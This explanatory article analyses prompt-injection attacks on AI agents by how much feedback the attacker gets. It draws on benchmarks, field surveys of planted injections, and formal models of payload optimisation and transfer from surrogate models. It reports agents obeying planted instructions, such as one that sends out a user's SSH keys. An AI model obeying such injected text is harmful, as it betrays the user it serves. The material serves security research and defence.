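# Open-loop and closed-loop attacks on AI agents: what an attacker can optimise without seeing the model's responses

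## What are open-loop and closed-loop attacks?

In an open-loop attack on an AI system, the attacker writes every malicious text before the system responds to any of them. In a closed-loop attack, the attacker sees some of the effect of an earlier text and uses it to write the next one. The distinction matters for AI agents that read emails, web pages and documents, because a person who plants instructions in such material often never finds out what the agent did with them.

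Here, an agent is a large language model connected to software tools, such as an email account, a calendar or a payment system. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the cycle agents typically follow. The model receives a system message, which sets out its role and tools, and then a task from the user. It reasons about the next step, calls a tool and receives the result, repeating these steps until it has finished the task.

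Suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarise the morning's emails, and the agent's email tool returns the text of twelve messages. One is a newsletter whose author, as a prank, has included an instruction for AI agents to end their summaries with the word "pineapple". The prank can work because the model receives the system message, user request and emails as one continuous sequence in which, as Hofer and colleagues point out, only special markers separate the parts. Nothing in the model's architecture stops the newsletter from steering it just as the user's request does.

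The payload is the instruction that the attacker plants. The target is the deployed agent and its defences, and each run of the target on content containing a payload counts as one attempt. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves the goal, and it means little without the number of attempts allowed per case.

### Injection and jailbreaking

The newsletter is a case of prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts text into a model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the user interface, for example to override the system message. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in outside content that the agent reads. Greshake (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described the indirect form and demonstrated it on real products, including Bing's GPT-4 chat.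 The attacker didn't need a direct interface to the product and only had to place instructions in data that the product was likely to retrieve. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) identifies three parties to an indirect attack: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an external source that has no authority to direct the agent.

In jailbreaking, the attacker is typically the user, and wants the model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection, by contrast, can request something harmless that no safety training forbids, such as the word "pineapple". Such a request is an attack only because of who made it.

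Jailbreaking and indirect injection also differ in what the attacker sees. A jailbreaker reads every reply and can rephrase at once. Hofer and colleagues note that research on automated attacks has mostly concerned jailbreaking. Both methods they test on agents were first used for jailbreaking. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) swaps individual tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text, guided by calculations on the model's internals. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) has a second language model write candidate payloads and revise them after seeing how the target model responded. Both try a text, measure its effect and improve it. Using them for indirect injection assumes that the attacker can measure the effect, which the newsletter's author may be unable to do.

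### The two terms, defined

The terms "open loop" and "closed loop" come from control engineering. A boiler on a timer runs open-loop because it heats for an hour whatever the temperature of the house. A thermostat closes the loop by using the measured temperature to control when the boiler runs. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to a textbook on feedback, calls a system closed-loop when its parts influence each other in a cycle, and open-loop when that cycle is broken. It says feedback is useful in practice because it lets a controller correct for conditions that were not known in advance.

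The distinction as used in decision theory fits attacks more closely. *Course Notes On Dynamic Optimization* (Russo, 2023) gives the example of a shop that orders stock over a season. An open-loop shopkeeper fixes all the orders before the season starts, while a closed-loop shopkeeper chooses a policy, which is a rule for setting each order based on the stock on the shelf at that date.

For an attacker with n attempts, the same two choices look like this:

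- An open-loop attacker chooses a list of payloads p₁, p₂, …, pₙ before the first attempt. A single email is the case n = 1.
- A closed-loop attacker chooses a list of rules μ₁, μ₂, …, μₙ. The payload at attempt k is pₖ = μₖ(p₁, f₁, …, pₖ₋₁, fₖ₋₁), where f₁ is the feedback from the first attempt, f₂ the feedback from the second, and so on.

Feedback here means anything the attacker learns from the target after an attempt, from its full output to just whether the attempt succeeded. The attack in *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows this formula almost exactly. A language model writes each new payload from the current one, the feedback on it, and all earlier payloads with their feedback. The feedback is one of four labels (success, partial success, detected, ignored) with a short explanation of why it applies.

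The agent's own cycle of tool calls and results is also a feedback loop, but it does not affect whether an attack is open-loop or closed-loop. An agent may take twenty steps after reading the newsletter, and the attack is still open-loop if the author's next newsletter does not depend on those steps.

An open-loop list is a closed-loop policy whose rules ignore the feedback, so with the same number of attempts, the best closed-loop attack does at least as well as the best open-loop one. Russo notes that the gap between them is usually called the value of information. A poorly designed search that uses feedback can still do worse than a well-chosen fixed list.

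The gap can also be zero. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming* (2015), a set of lecture slides, states that open loop is as good as closed loop in deterministic problems, where the decision-maker can work out beforehand what each action will lead to. Likewise, an attacker who could predict exactly how the target handles every payload would gain nothing by watching its responses. Real attackers can't predict nearly that well, because they may not know which model the agent runs on, what its system message contains or which filters sit in front of it, and the same payload can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

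The slides illustrate the value of information with a two-game chess match. Suppose that bold play wins a game 45% of the time and otherwise loses, that timid play draws 90% of the time and otherwise loses, and that a tied match counts as half a win. The best plan a player can fix in advance is to play boldly twice, which gives an expected score of 0.45. A player who looks at the score after the first game and plays timidly only when ahead gets about 0.55. Both players know the same odds, so the difference comes entirely from seeing that score. Experiments on AI agents seldom isolate the effect of feedback this clearly.

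### Levels of access

How much a closed-loop attacker can do depends on what each query returns. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can observe its internal states and compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. With black-box access and scores, the attacker sends inputs and receives the probabilities, or equivalent numbers, that the model assigns to possible outputs. With black-box access and text only, the attacker sees only the model's final written output.

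Indirect injection calls for two lower levels. Success-only feedback shows whether an attempt worked and nothing more. Below it comes no feedback at all.

In the newsletter example, a white-box attacker can calculate which change of wording would most increase the probability of "pineapple". An attacker with scores can see that probability after each rewording but has to guess which rewordings to try. An attacker with text only can read the summary and tell a near miss from a refusal. Feedback would be success-only if the prank instead asked the agent to send the attacker a reply. A reply would mean success, but an empty inbox would look the same whether a filter removed the payload, the model disregarded it, or the agent never opened the message. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) lists effects of this kind among the side channels that let attackers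 infer an agent's state without direct access to the model.

Experiments do not always fit one level. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who sees much more than most email senders do. This attacker can watch the agent's visible actions and the results of its tool calls, but cannot see the system message, the user's request or the model's internals.

Hofer and colleagues treat access to the model and knowledge of the situation as independent axes. A "single-task" attacker knows the user's exact request and the state of the environment, down to file names. A "task-universal" attacker knows neither and looks for one payload that works across many plausible requests. The newsletter's author is a task-universal attacker, since subscribers may ask their agents for a summary, a translation or a search. In *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) account for this uncertainty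 by defining the attacker's objective as maximising the probability of the malicious action, averaged over the requests that users make.

### Three meanings of "adaptive"

Papers on prompt injection often describe an attack as "adaptive", and they mean at least three things by it.

"Adaptive" sometimes means that an attack uses feedback from the target. Hou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection*, say that most existing adaptive attacks query the target repeatedly and refine their payloads against it, which makes them closed-loop.

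Elsewhere, "adaptive" refers to knowledge of the defence. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) matches the attack to the defence, and modifies the objective where the attack must fool a detector as well as the agent. An attack designed with such knowledge is defence-aware, even if the attacker gets no feedback. For example, someone who has read how a filter works can write one email to get past it.

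Sometimes "adaptive" refers to the number of attempts. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) runs several fixed attacks on each test case and counts the case as lost if any of them succeeds. The paper describes this as modelling an adaptive attacker, although no payload depends on a response. *LoopTrap* (2026), which studies payloads that keep an agent working long after it should have stopped, scores some of its comparison attacks in much the same way, counting a success if any of a series of independent tries works, but it calls those attacks non-adaptive.

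The email agent shows how the three come apart.

| Attack on the email agent | Feedback from the target | Knowledge of the defence | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One newsletter, written without a thought for filters | No | No | 1 |
| One newsletter, written to get past a filter whose design is public | No | Yes | 1 |
| Fifty different newsletters, all written beforehand | No | No | 50 |
| Two newsletters, the second reworded after a look at the first summary | Yes | No | 2 |
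| Fifty newsletters, each reworded after the last, against a known filter | Yes | Yes | 50 |

An attacker needs a second attempt to use what the first one revealed. A fair comparison for the two-newsletter attacker is therefore an open-loop attacker who also gets two newsletters.

When an experiment changes several of these things at once, its result is hard to attribute. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* reports a test of 16 cases on an agent built on the Llama3-8B model. Against a defence that works through instructions in the prompt, the optimised attack raised the success rate from 6.25% to 43.75%. Against a detector, it raised the rate from zero to 31.25%. The largest rise, from 6.25% to 56.25%, came with no defence in place. The figures are rough because there were only 16 cases, but knowledge of a defence cannot explain the gain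 when there was no defence. That gain must have come from the optimisation itself, which used GCG and so drew on the model's internals.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately use "adaptive" in both senses. Their attacker changes strategy to counter the defence's design and uses considerable resources to do so, and the attack methods they describe also learn from the model's responses. They contrast this attacker with a static attack set, which is a collection of payloads written before the defence existed and reused unchanged. Most of the 12 defences they examined did well against the weaker tests and badly against the stronger attacker. Because that attacker had other advantages besides feedback, the comparison cannot show how much feedback alone contributed.

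### Built in a loop, delivered without one

Many attacks are closed-loop while the attacker develops them and open-loop when they reach the victim. The newsletter's author could rehearse by setting up an email agent at home and sending it drafts all week, then mail the draft that works best to subscribers once. The agent at home is a surrogate, a model that the attacker can query or inspect in place of the target. If the draft also works on the subscribers' agents, which may run on different models, the attack has transferred.

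Hou and colleagues turn this into a strict protocol that they call one-shot indirect prompt injection. Their system attacks agents on a set of training cases, reviews the successes and failures, and distils them into a store of written strategies, which the researchers then freeze. For each new test case, the system writes one payload and the target runs once. The result cannot influence later payloads. The attacker still knows some things beforehand, such as the user's instruction, the agent's public role and a description of the tool the attack is meant to trigger. A real attacker without feedback will often lack this information too.

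White-box access usually leads to the same mixed form. An attacker who downloads an openly released model's weights can run GCG on that copy without limit, but the finished payload still has to work on a deployed agent with its own system message and filters. Hofer and colleagues tested GCG on GPT-5, whose weights are not public, by optimising payloads on smaller open models and sending them to GPT-5 unchanged. That attack is open-loop with respect to GPT-5, however much computation the optimisation took. How much of the benefit of live feedback an attacker can recover by optimising on a copy or a different model is an empirical question.

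### Three test environments

Most of the experiments on these questions run in one of three public test environments.

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and online banking. It began with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, and Hofer and colleagues now put the number of security test cases at over 900. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the environment, such as whether an email was sent, so no language model has to judge the outcome.

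*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang et al., 2024) pairs 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. The attacker tries to cause direct harm, such as an unauthorised payment, in some cases and to steal data in the others. Each test gives the agent a ready-made tool result containing the attacker's fixed instruction and records what the agent does next.

Agent Security Bench covers ten scenarios, including finance and autonomous driving, and has over 400 tools. It tests direct and indirect prompt injection, as well as attacks on an agent's memory and system message. Its tools return prewritten outputs. Hou and colleagues warn that its released code for indirect injection inflates the success rates by forcing the attacker's tool into every stage of the agent's workflow.

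## What can someone who plants an injection observe?

A person who types into a chatbot reads every reply, and a failed attempt usually comes with a clue, such as a refusal or a half-finished action. The author of the newsletter with the "pineapple" prank gets no such clue, because the summaries go to the subscribers. The author also starts out knowing less, and usually has no idea

- what the user will ask the agent to do
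- what the agent's system message contains
- which model the agent runs on, and which version of it
- which filters or other defences are in place
- what other text the model will read alongside the payload
- whether the agent will read the payload at all

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that attacks succeeded far more often when the user's request named no action and left the agent to do whatever the content called for.

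The attacker also can't control the form in which the text reaches the model. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 100 injections from real web pages and had 13 models summarise the pages. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, 1.1% when they received its HTML code, and 0.2% when they received the server's complete raw response. The researchers attribute the difference to markup, which can show a model that the page hides the instruction from human readers and which plain text lacks. Part of the drop also occurred because the longer formats exceeded some models' input limits and about a quarter of the raw-response runs ended in an error.

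Some payloads never reach a model. Just over half of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected were in HTTP headers, the technical lines that a server sends before a page. An agent that works only from the page's text does not receive them. The site's owner, unlike the sender of an email, can check the server's log, but the log shows only that some program fetched the page, not what the program passed to a model.

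### Which signals come back

Some injected instructions give the attacker feedback when the agent follows them. If the agent pays the attacker, sends them a message or visits a link they control, the attacker sees the payment, message or visit.

An attacker can observe more when the agent acts in public. If a bot posts on a forum or fills in a form, whoever planted the payload can read what it wrote, even if the payload failed. Many site owners use injections to find out whether a visitor is a machine. Khodayari and colleagues put 3,096 of the 15,387 injections they studied, about a fifth, in this group. Most of these are instructions for an AI system to include a telltale element in its response, for example on a sign-up form or in a support chat. Another 598 are traps meant to make it contact an outside address or otherwise reveal itself.

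Automated reviewers can also give an attacker feedback. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a web page designed to get a scam advertisement past an AI reviewer. An advertiser normally learns whether a platform has accepted or rejected an advertisement. Of the situations described here, this is the most like a chat, although the advertiser sees the verdict but not the model's reasons.

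The pineapple prank gives the person who planted it no feedback, and many real injections give little more. The largest group in the survey by Khodayari and colleagues, with 8,469 injections, tries to make the reading system produce junk such as random numbers. If one works, the junk usually ends up in the output of somebody else's scraper (a program that collects web content), and the site's owner is unlikely to see it.

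### Why failures are hard to count

Ma and colleagues give the example of an injection that redirects payments to the attacker's account. The attacker can count the payments that arrive but cannot learn how many times the injection failed.

If N agents read a payload and each obeys with probability q, the attacker should expect N × q successes. The attacker sees roughly this product but not N or q. For example, three payments could come from ten agents reading a strong payload or from a thousand reading a weak one.

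Failures also have different causes, which need different remedies. In the summarising test, Khodayari and colleagues ran commercial models of undisclosed size, such as GPT, 800 times. The models obeyed the injection in 5 runs and pointed it out in 201, and 31 runs ended in an error. In most of the others, the model wrote its summary without obeying or mentioning the injection. An attacker who knew that the model had recognised the payload might disguise it better, and one who knew that the page was too long might shorten it, but someone outside can't tell these runs apart. At 5 successes in 800 runs, the attacker would also wait through about 160 readings, on average, for each success.

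Feedback from few attempts is unreliable as well as scarce. Suppose one payload works 30% of the time and another 10%. If an agent reads each once, the better payload gets more successes only 27% of the time, and usually both fail. With ten readings each, it gets more successes about 81% of the time. If the true rates were 1.2% and 0.6%, which is nearer to what the larger models showed in the summarising test, the attacker would need roughly 500 readings of each payload for the same 81% chance.

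Delay adds to the difficulty. A weekly newsletter gives its author about fifty attempts a year, and during that year the agent's provider may change the model or add a filter, making early feedback out of date. Some evidence suggests that people who plant injections on web pages tend to leave them there. Khodayari and colleagues looked up archived copies of the pages they had found in October 2025, and 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection. They did not compare the wording, so some owners may have revised their injections in the meantime.

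### What published threat models assume

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, sees and can do. Three recent papers on indirect injection make very different assumptions about what the attacker can observe of the target.

| Threat model | Seen after an attempt | Known beforehand | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The full visible trajectory: the agent's actions and the results of its tool calls | Neither the user's request nor the system message | An agent that works in public, or one that the attacker runs |
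| Ma and colleagues | The number of successes across a set of user requests | General types of defence, but neither the request nor the defence in use | A goal that leaves a trace with the attacker, such as a payment |
| Hou and colleagues | Nothing | The user's request, the agent's public role and the tool to be triggered | A single message to a private assistant whose task is predictable |

Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the user's request but can tell whether the agent detected the injection or ignored it. These assumptions suit an agent that serves other people and leaves a public record of its work. They fit less well when the attacker runs the agent personally, as one can with a coding assistant, because that attacker sees the full trajectory but also types the user's request. They also fit less well when the attacker emails a private assistant, because the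 attacker hears nothing back in either case and cannot tell "detected" from "ignored".

Ma and colleagues assume the attacker sees a count of successes. This is closer to what a thief could collect, but their experiment makes the count more informative than it would be outside the laboratory. Every candidate payload for a given attack goal runs on the same set of user requests, so a higher count means a higher success rate. On the open web, one version of a page may get ten times as many AI readers as the next, so a higher count may only reflect more traffic. Their attacker can also submit new content repeatedly, which is easier for someone posting hotel reviews than for someone who has to get a second email past a wary recipient.

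Hou and colleagues allow the attacker prior knowledge that is realistic for only some products. An outsider might guess what a user will ask of a narrow product, such as a tool that only screens job applications, but requests to a general assistant are much harder to predict.

### Injections on live web pages

Field surveys show which injections people have planted. In the most detailed one, Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. Their software looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, and they added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. This produced 31,206 matches. Two reviewers, working partly on groups of similar matches, removed tutorials, news articles and other texts that only discuss injection,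 which left 15,387 confirmed cases. In Common Crawl alone, about eight pages per million contained a confirmed injection.

Site operators placed 78% of the injections on their own sites, and many wanted to keep scrapers away or protect personal information. Another 1,521 injections were meant to improve the reputation of a product, a business or a job candidate. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or system messages.

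Google scanned several monthly editions of the same archive, each with two to three billion pages. Its researchers searched for known phrases, used Gemini to classify each match by intent, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, search-engine manipulation, attempts to deter AI agents, and a small number of malicious attempts at theft or destruction. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. The researchers saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft attacks that security researchers had published in 2025.

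Unit 42 used Palo Alto Networks' security data and describes 12 cases in detail, including attempts to make agents buy running shoes, donate money and delete a database. It classifies 85.2% of the methods used to get around a model's safeguards as social engineering, such as a false claim of authority. It gives percentages without a total, so they are hard to compare with those in the other surveys.

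The scam advertisement was the most elaborate of these cases. Its page contained 24 injection attempts that hid much the same demand in different ways, and the attacker had labelled the methods in the page's code. Sending every version at once is an open-loop way to deal with not knowing which will get through. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an ad-checking agent in real use.

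None of the three surveys counts optimised payloads. Khodayari and colleagues come closest, describing most of the injections they found as static strings. When they grouped the injections by wording, 54 templates covered 95% of them. A payload tuned to one particular agent would more likely be in the remaining 5%, perhaps among the 144 templates that appeared only once. But how often a template appears is only a loose guide, because people copy payloads that work.

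The surveys searched for stock phrases, which is a good way to find crude injections but may miss a payload that an algorithm has reworded to avoid such phrases. This method also misses sites that show the payload only to AI agents, as Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge. The finished text doesn't reliably show how someone produced it either, because a fluent paragraph could be a first draft or the best of many versions tested over a week. The surveys support the claim that the injections which are easy to find on the open web are mostly simple and copied, but they don't show how often attackers optimise the ones that are hard to find.

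### Injections in email

There is less evidence from email. Microsoft (2026) reported on companies that hide instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. When a reader clicks, their assistant receives an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. In 60 days of AI-related links from email traffic, Microsoft found 50 distinct such prompts from 31 companies. These prompts take effect only when somebody clicks, unlike a payload in the body of an email that an agent reads unprompted. Before publishing a button, a company can also test it on its own assistant.

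*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026), from the email-security firm Sublime Security, reports that almost all the injections the firm sees in real email try to persuade AI security tools that a message is harmless. The firm describes injection against agents that manage mailboxes as mostly "proof of concept" and expects little of it until such agents become common. Both statements rest on what one vendor sees, but they suggest that most attackers do not yet target private email agents, the standard example in research on indirect injection. Senders who target security tools do get some feedback, because a phishing message that gets past the tools may bring in a victim's password.

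In the public challenge behind *LLMail-Inject* (2025), participants adapted their emails as they repeatedly tried to make a simulated email assistant call tools without authorisation. They had signed up to attack a test system, so their persistence is weak evidence about what criminals do.

### Products that researchers could test themselves

An attacker who cannot watch the victim's agent can often buy or install the same product. The best-known disclosed case is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Hive Security dates it to June 2025 and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. An attacker could use it to extract data from a victim's account without the victim clicking on anything. A real attacker could not have seen what Copilot did inside the victim's organisation. But a researcher with a subscription can email their own account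 and read each response before writing the next email.

Hive Security also lists a 2025 vulnerability in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, that allowed an injection to run code. Cursor runs on the user's computer, so a tester can repeat an attempt at will and see what the agent does each time.

Someone who owns the system can also count failures. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes a laboratory test for the security company Forcepoint on a single email summariser with no safeguards. He set the criteria for success in advance and ran both ordinary and injected emails through the system. He could report that the payload worked in every run because he had all the outputs. Someone who sent the same email to a stranger would not have seen those outputs.

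## What can be optimised without any response from the target?

An attacker who never sees the target's responses can still estimate which wording is most likely to succeed. Whoever wrote the pineapple newsletter might reason that most subscribers' agents run on a few well-known models and that most users ask for a summary. A wording that is likely to work fairly well when any of those models is asked for a summary is then a better choice than one that works very well only with a single, less likely pairing of model and request.

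### The blind attacker's objective

A blind attacker is one who gets no feedback. Let θ stand for everything this attacker doesn't know about a reading of the payload, from the model to the surrounding text. Let b(θ) be the probability that the attacker gives to each possibility, and s(p, θ) the probability that payload p succeeds in that case. With one attempt, the attacker chooses the payload that maximises the expected success rate:

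J(p) = Σ b(θ) · s(p, θ), summed over every θ

A more cautious attacker maximises the worst case, the smallest value of s(p, θ) over all the θ that seem possible. This doesn't require assigning probabilities to θ, but one very well defended target can determine which p the attacker chooses, even if the attacker is unlikely to meet that target.

With n attempts at the same target, the attacker chooses a list and wants at least one payload on it to work. If the attempts are independent once θ is fixed, the probability of that is

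F(p₁, …, pₙ) = Σ b(θ) · [1 − (1 − s(p₁, θ)) × … × (1 − s(pₙ, θ))]

A payload adds most to F in the cases where the other payloads on the list fail, so a good list contains payloads with different weaknesses.

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies the single-payload objective to agents that have many tools. These agents retrieve a shortlist of tools whose descriptions resemble the user's request, and a language model then picks one. The attacker publishes a tool and wants agents to pick it. The attacker cannot query the target. They know the general task, such as checking the weather, but not the users' exact requests, the other tools or the length of the shortlist.

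The attacker therefore builds a surrogate of the whole system. A language model writes stand-in requests, and the attacker looks for the tool description that makes the surrogate pick the attacker's tool for the largest share of them. This is J(p) with equal weight on each stand-in request. The descriptions can also work on other models. On one benchmark, descriptions optimised on a surrogate that used Llama-3.3-70B had a 96.43% success rate against GPT-4o.

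### An example with three types of target

Suppose there are three types of target, and the attacker has three payloads to choose from. The percentages under each type are success rates.

| | Type A (50% of targets) | Type B (30%) | Type C (20%) | Expected success | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload 1 | 60% | 5% | 5% | 32.5% | 5% |
| Payload 2 | 30% | 40% | 30% | 33.0% | 30% |
| Payload 3 | 5% | 70% | 10% | 25.5% | 5% |

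Payload 2 is the best single choice for a blind attacker. An attacker who knew the type would use payload 1 against A, payload 3 against B and payload 2 against C, and would succeed 57% of the time. Knowing the type therefore raises the success rate of an attacker with one attempt by 24 percentage points.

The choice between payloads 1 and 2 is very sensitive to the attacker's beliefs about the mix of targets. If type A made up 51% of targets and type B 29%, payload 1 would have the higher expected success rate. Choosing the wrong payload would lower that rate only slightly, because the two rates would still be almost equal. But if the attacker is badly wrong and most targets are type C, payload 1 will succeed about 5% of the time and payload 2 about 30%.

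### Averaging over contexts

Real attackers face far more than three possibilities, so they must estimate J(p) from a sample. Researchers who study image classifiers call this approach "expectation over transformation". To make a picture that fools a classifier from any camera angle, a researcher generates random rotations, distances and lighting conditions, and adjusts the picture until it works well on average across them. For a payload, the attacker would vary the model, the user's request, the neighbouring emails and the payload's position among them.

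A payload that works across a wide range of contexts is often called universal. Ma and colleagues count a payload's successes on the target itself. A blind attacker can look for a universal payload by counting successes on a surrogate instead.

Small samples are as unreliable here as they are with live feedback. With 100 simulated readings, an estimated success rate of 33% has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, which is far too large to distinguish payload 1 from payload 2. If the attacker tests many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will usually overstate the candidate's true success rate, and the attacker can measure the excess only by retesting on fresh contexts.

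The sample also has to include the kinds of variation that affect whether the attack works. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) optimised short strings that make a search system return a malicious text. They optimised each string for the beginning of the text, then tested it in other positions. With most of the search models they tested, the system still returned the text for more than half of the queries, but with OpenAI's, the rate fell from 80% to almost zero when they moved the string to position 20. An attacker who had tested only the first position would have missed this drop.

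### Getting the agent to read the payload

Many agents search a large collection of emails or documents and pass only the most relevant items to the model. An attack on such an agent succeeds with a probability of

P(the search returns the payload) × P(the model obeys it, once returned)

If the first factor is zero, the wording of the instruction makes no difference. Much research on injection does not test this factor, for example by having the user ask about the latest email and making the malicious email the latest one.

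Chang and colleagues tested whether a search would return malicious texts added to 11 public collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. They took 100 queries for each collection, added one malicious text per query, and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. The search compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Unoptimised malicious texts never reached the top five. Copying the user's query into the text helped somewhat, but worked only about 20% of the time on one collection of arguments.

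The researchers then looked for a short prefix that would make the malicious text's embedding more similar to the query's. Prefixes of five to ten tokens gave nearly perfect results on seven of the collections. The harder collections needed about 15 tokens to reach 80% or more. In one complete test, a single email with such a prefix led a system built on GPT-4o to send out the user's SSH keys (login credentials for other computers) in about 80% of trials.

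The difficulty of getting the malicious text retrieved depended on how closely the fifth-best genuine document matched the query, since the malicious text had to rank above that document. The size of the collection had no visible effect. A blind attacker can therefore make retrieval easier by choosing a subject that few genuine documents cover well.

The attacker can query the embedding model but sees neither the document collection nor anything the agent does. The method sends the embedding model up to 150,000 queries and receives an exact embedding each time, which costs about $0.21 per target query on OpenAI's service. It also assumes that the attacker knows the target query, although users word the same question in many ways. Shi and colleagues account for this variation by making the first part of their tool description similar, on average, to all the stand-in requests. They write the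 second part to get the model to choose the tool once it is on the shortlist.

### Adversarial Example Games

The expected success rate is only as good as the attacker's beliefs about the targets. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, take the worst-case approach instead and develop a theory of it for image classifiers. Their attacker makes small changes to a picture so that a classifier mislabels it, and cannot send the classifier a single query. They assume that the attacker

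- knows a class of classifiers that includes the target, such as all networks of a certain design
- has data similar to the target's training data
- has the pictures to alter, and may change each by no more than a set amount
- can train a stand-in classifier from the same class

The attack is framed as a game between a generator, which alters the pictures, and the stand-in classifier, which learns to label the altered pictures correctly. The score L(f, g) is the average loss of classifier f on pictures altered by generator g, where a higher loss means worse labels. The generator is trained to raise this loss and the classifier to lower it.

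The main result is that, under certain conditions, the order of play doesn't matter:

max over g of [min over f of L(f, g)] = min over f of [max over g of L(f, g)]

On the left, the attacker commits to a generator first and then faces the classifier with the lowest loss against it. On the right, the classifier is chosen first and the attacker responds with full knowledge of it. When the two sides are equal, the game has an equilibrium, and the equilibrium generator causes at least that shared value of loss for every classifier in the class. The target belongs to the class, so the attacker has this guarantee against it without making any queries.

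The theory guarantees that a blind attacker loses nothing against the classifier that is hardest to fool, but the loss against easier ones can be large. In the three-type example, the hardest classifier is type C. No payload succeeds more than 30% of the time against type C, and payload 2 succeeds at least 30% of the time against every type, so an attacker who learned that the target was type C would still send payload 2. An attacker who learned that the target was type B could switch to payload 3 and raise the success rate from 40% to 70%.

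The equilibrium attack is generally a random choice between payloads. Suppose one payload always gets past filter X and never past filter Y, and another does the reverse. Always using the same payload has a worst-case success rate of zero, but choosing between them by coin toss gives a 50% success rate against either filter.

The result needs strong conditions. The generator must be able to produce any permitted alteration, and the class of classifiers must be convex, meaning that blending the outputs of any two members gives another member. Linear classifiers with fixed features and the class of all possible classifiers are both convex. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks of one fixed design are not. They argue that these networks come close enough to approximate the equilibrium, but they don't prove that training will reach it.

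The experiments used small images. When the attacker knew the target's design but not its exact training data, the attack succeeded 87.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, compared with 84.0% for the best earlier method. On handwritten digits, it tied with the best earlier method at 89.5%. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attacks, it raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%.

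The theory fits injected text only loosely. An altered image has to stay close to the original, and the proof depends on a measure of that distance, but an injected instruction has no original. The generator can learn through small adjustments because pixels can change by tiny amounts, but words can't. The attacker would also need to specify a class of agents wide enough to include the target's model, system message and filters, and then repeatedly retrain a stand-in agent from that class. Bose and colleagues ran no experiments on text. An injection attacker can directly use only their worst-case objective and the idea of choosing a payload at random when no single one covers every target.

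*SoK* (2024) surveys what attackers know in research on adversarial examples, and says the order of play and whether the game repeats are key to understanding the problem in practice. In Adversarial Example Games, the attacker's only move against the real target is to submit the finished attack. An attacker with several attempts can combine payloads and may learn something between attempts.

### Two attempts at one target

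Suppose the attacker in the three-type example has two attempts, with independent outcomes once the type is fixed. The best fixed pair is payloads 1 and 2, which succeeds with a probability of

0.5 × (1 − 0.40 × 0.70) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.60) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.70) = 55.6%

Payloads 1 and 3 are each worse than payload 2 when sent alone, but together they reach 55.4%, compared with 54.9% for sending payload 2 twice. Payload 1 covers type A and payload 3 covers type B, so they tend to fail in different cases.

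Suppose the first response reveals the target's type, perhaps because one product words its replies in a characteristic way. The attacker's best plan is to open with payload 2 and, if it fails, to try payload 1 against type A, payload 3 against type B, or payload 2 again against type C. This plan succeeds 70.8% of the time.

A partial clue provides most of that gain. If the response shows only whether the target is type A, the attacker can open with payload 2, then send payload 1 if the target is type A and payload 3 if it isn't. The success rate is then 68.0%.

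### Why "it failed" doesn't improve on the best list

Even with success-only feedback, a failure carries some information. If payload 1 fails, the probability of type A drops from 50% to about 30% and the probability of type B rises from 30% to about 42%. The best second payload is then payload 2. But the attacker would have sent the same two payloads without any feedback, so the overall success rate is still 55.6%.

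The same is true for any number of attempts. Consider an attacker who has one target, stops at the first success, and otherwise learns only that the attempt failed. Suppose first that the rules μ₁, μ₂, …, μₙ of the closed-loop plan are deterministic.

1. The first payload has no history to depend on, so the attacker can write it down in advance.
2. The attacker makes a second attempt only if the first one failed. The second payload is therefore μ₂(p₁, failed), which the attacker can also work out in advance.
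3. The attacker reaches attempt k only if all the earlier attempts failed. The history at that point is p₁, failed, p₂, failed, and so on up to pₖ₋₁, failed. Nothing in it is unknown beforehand, so the attacker can work out pₖ too.

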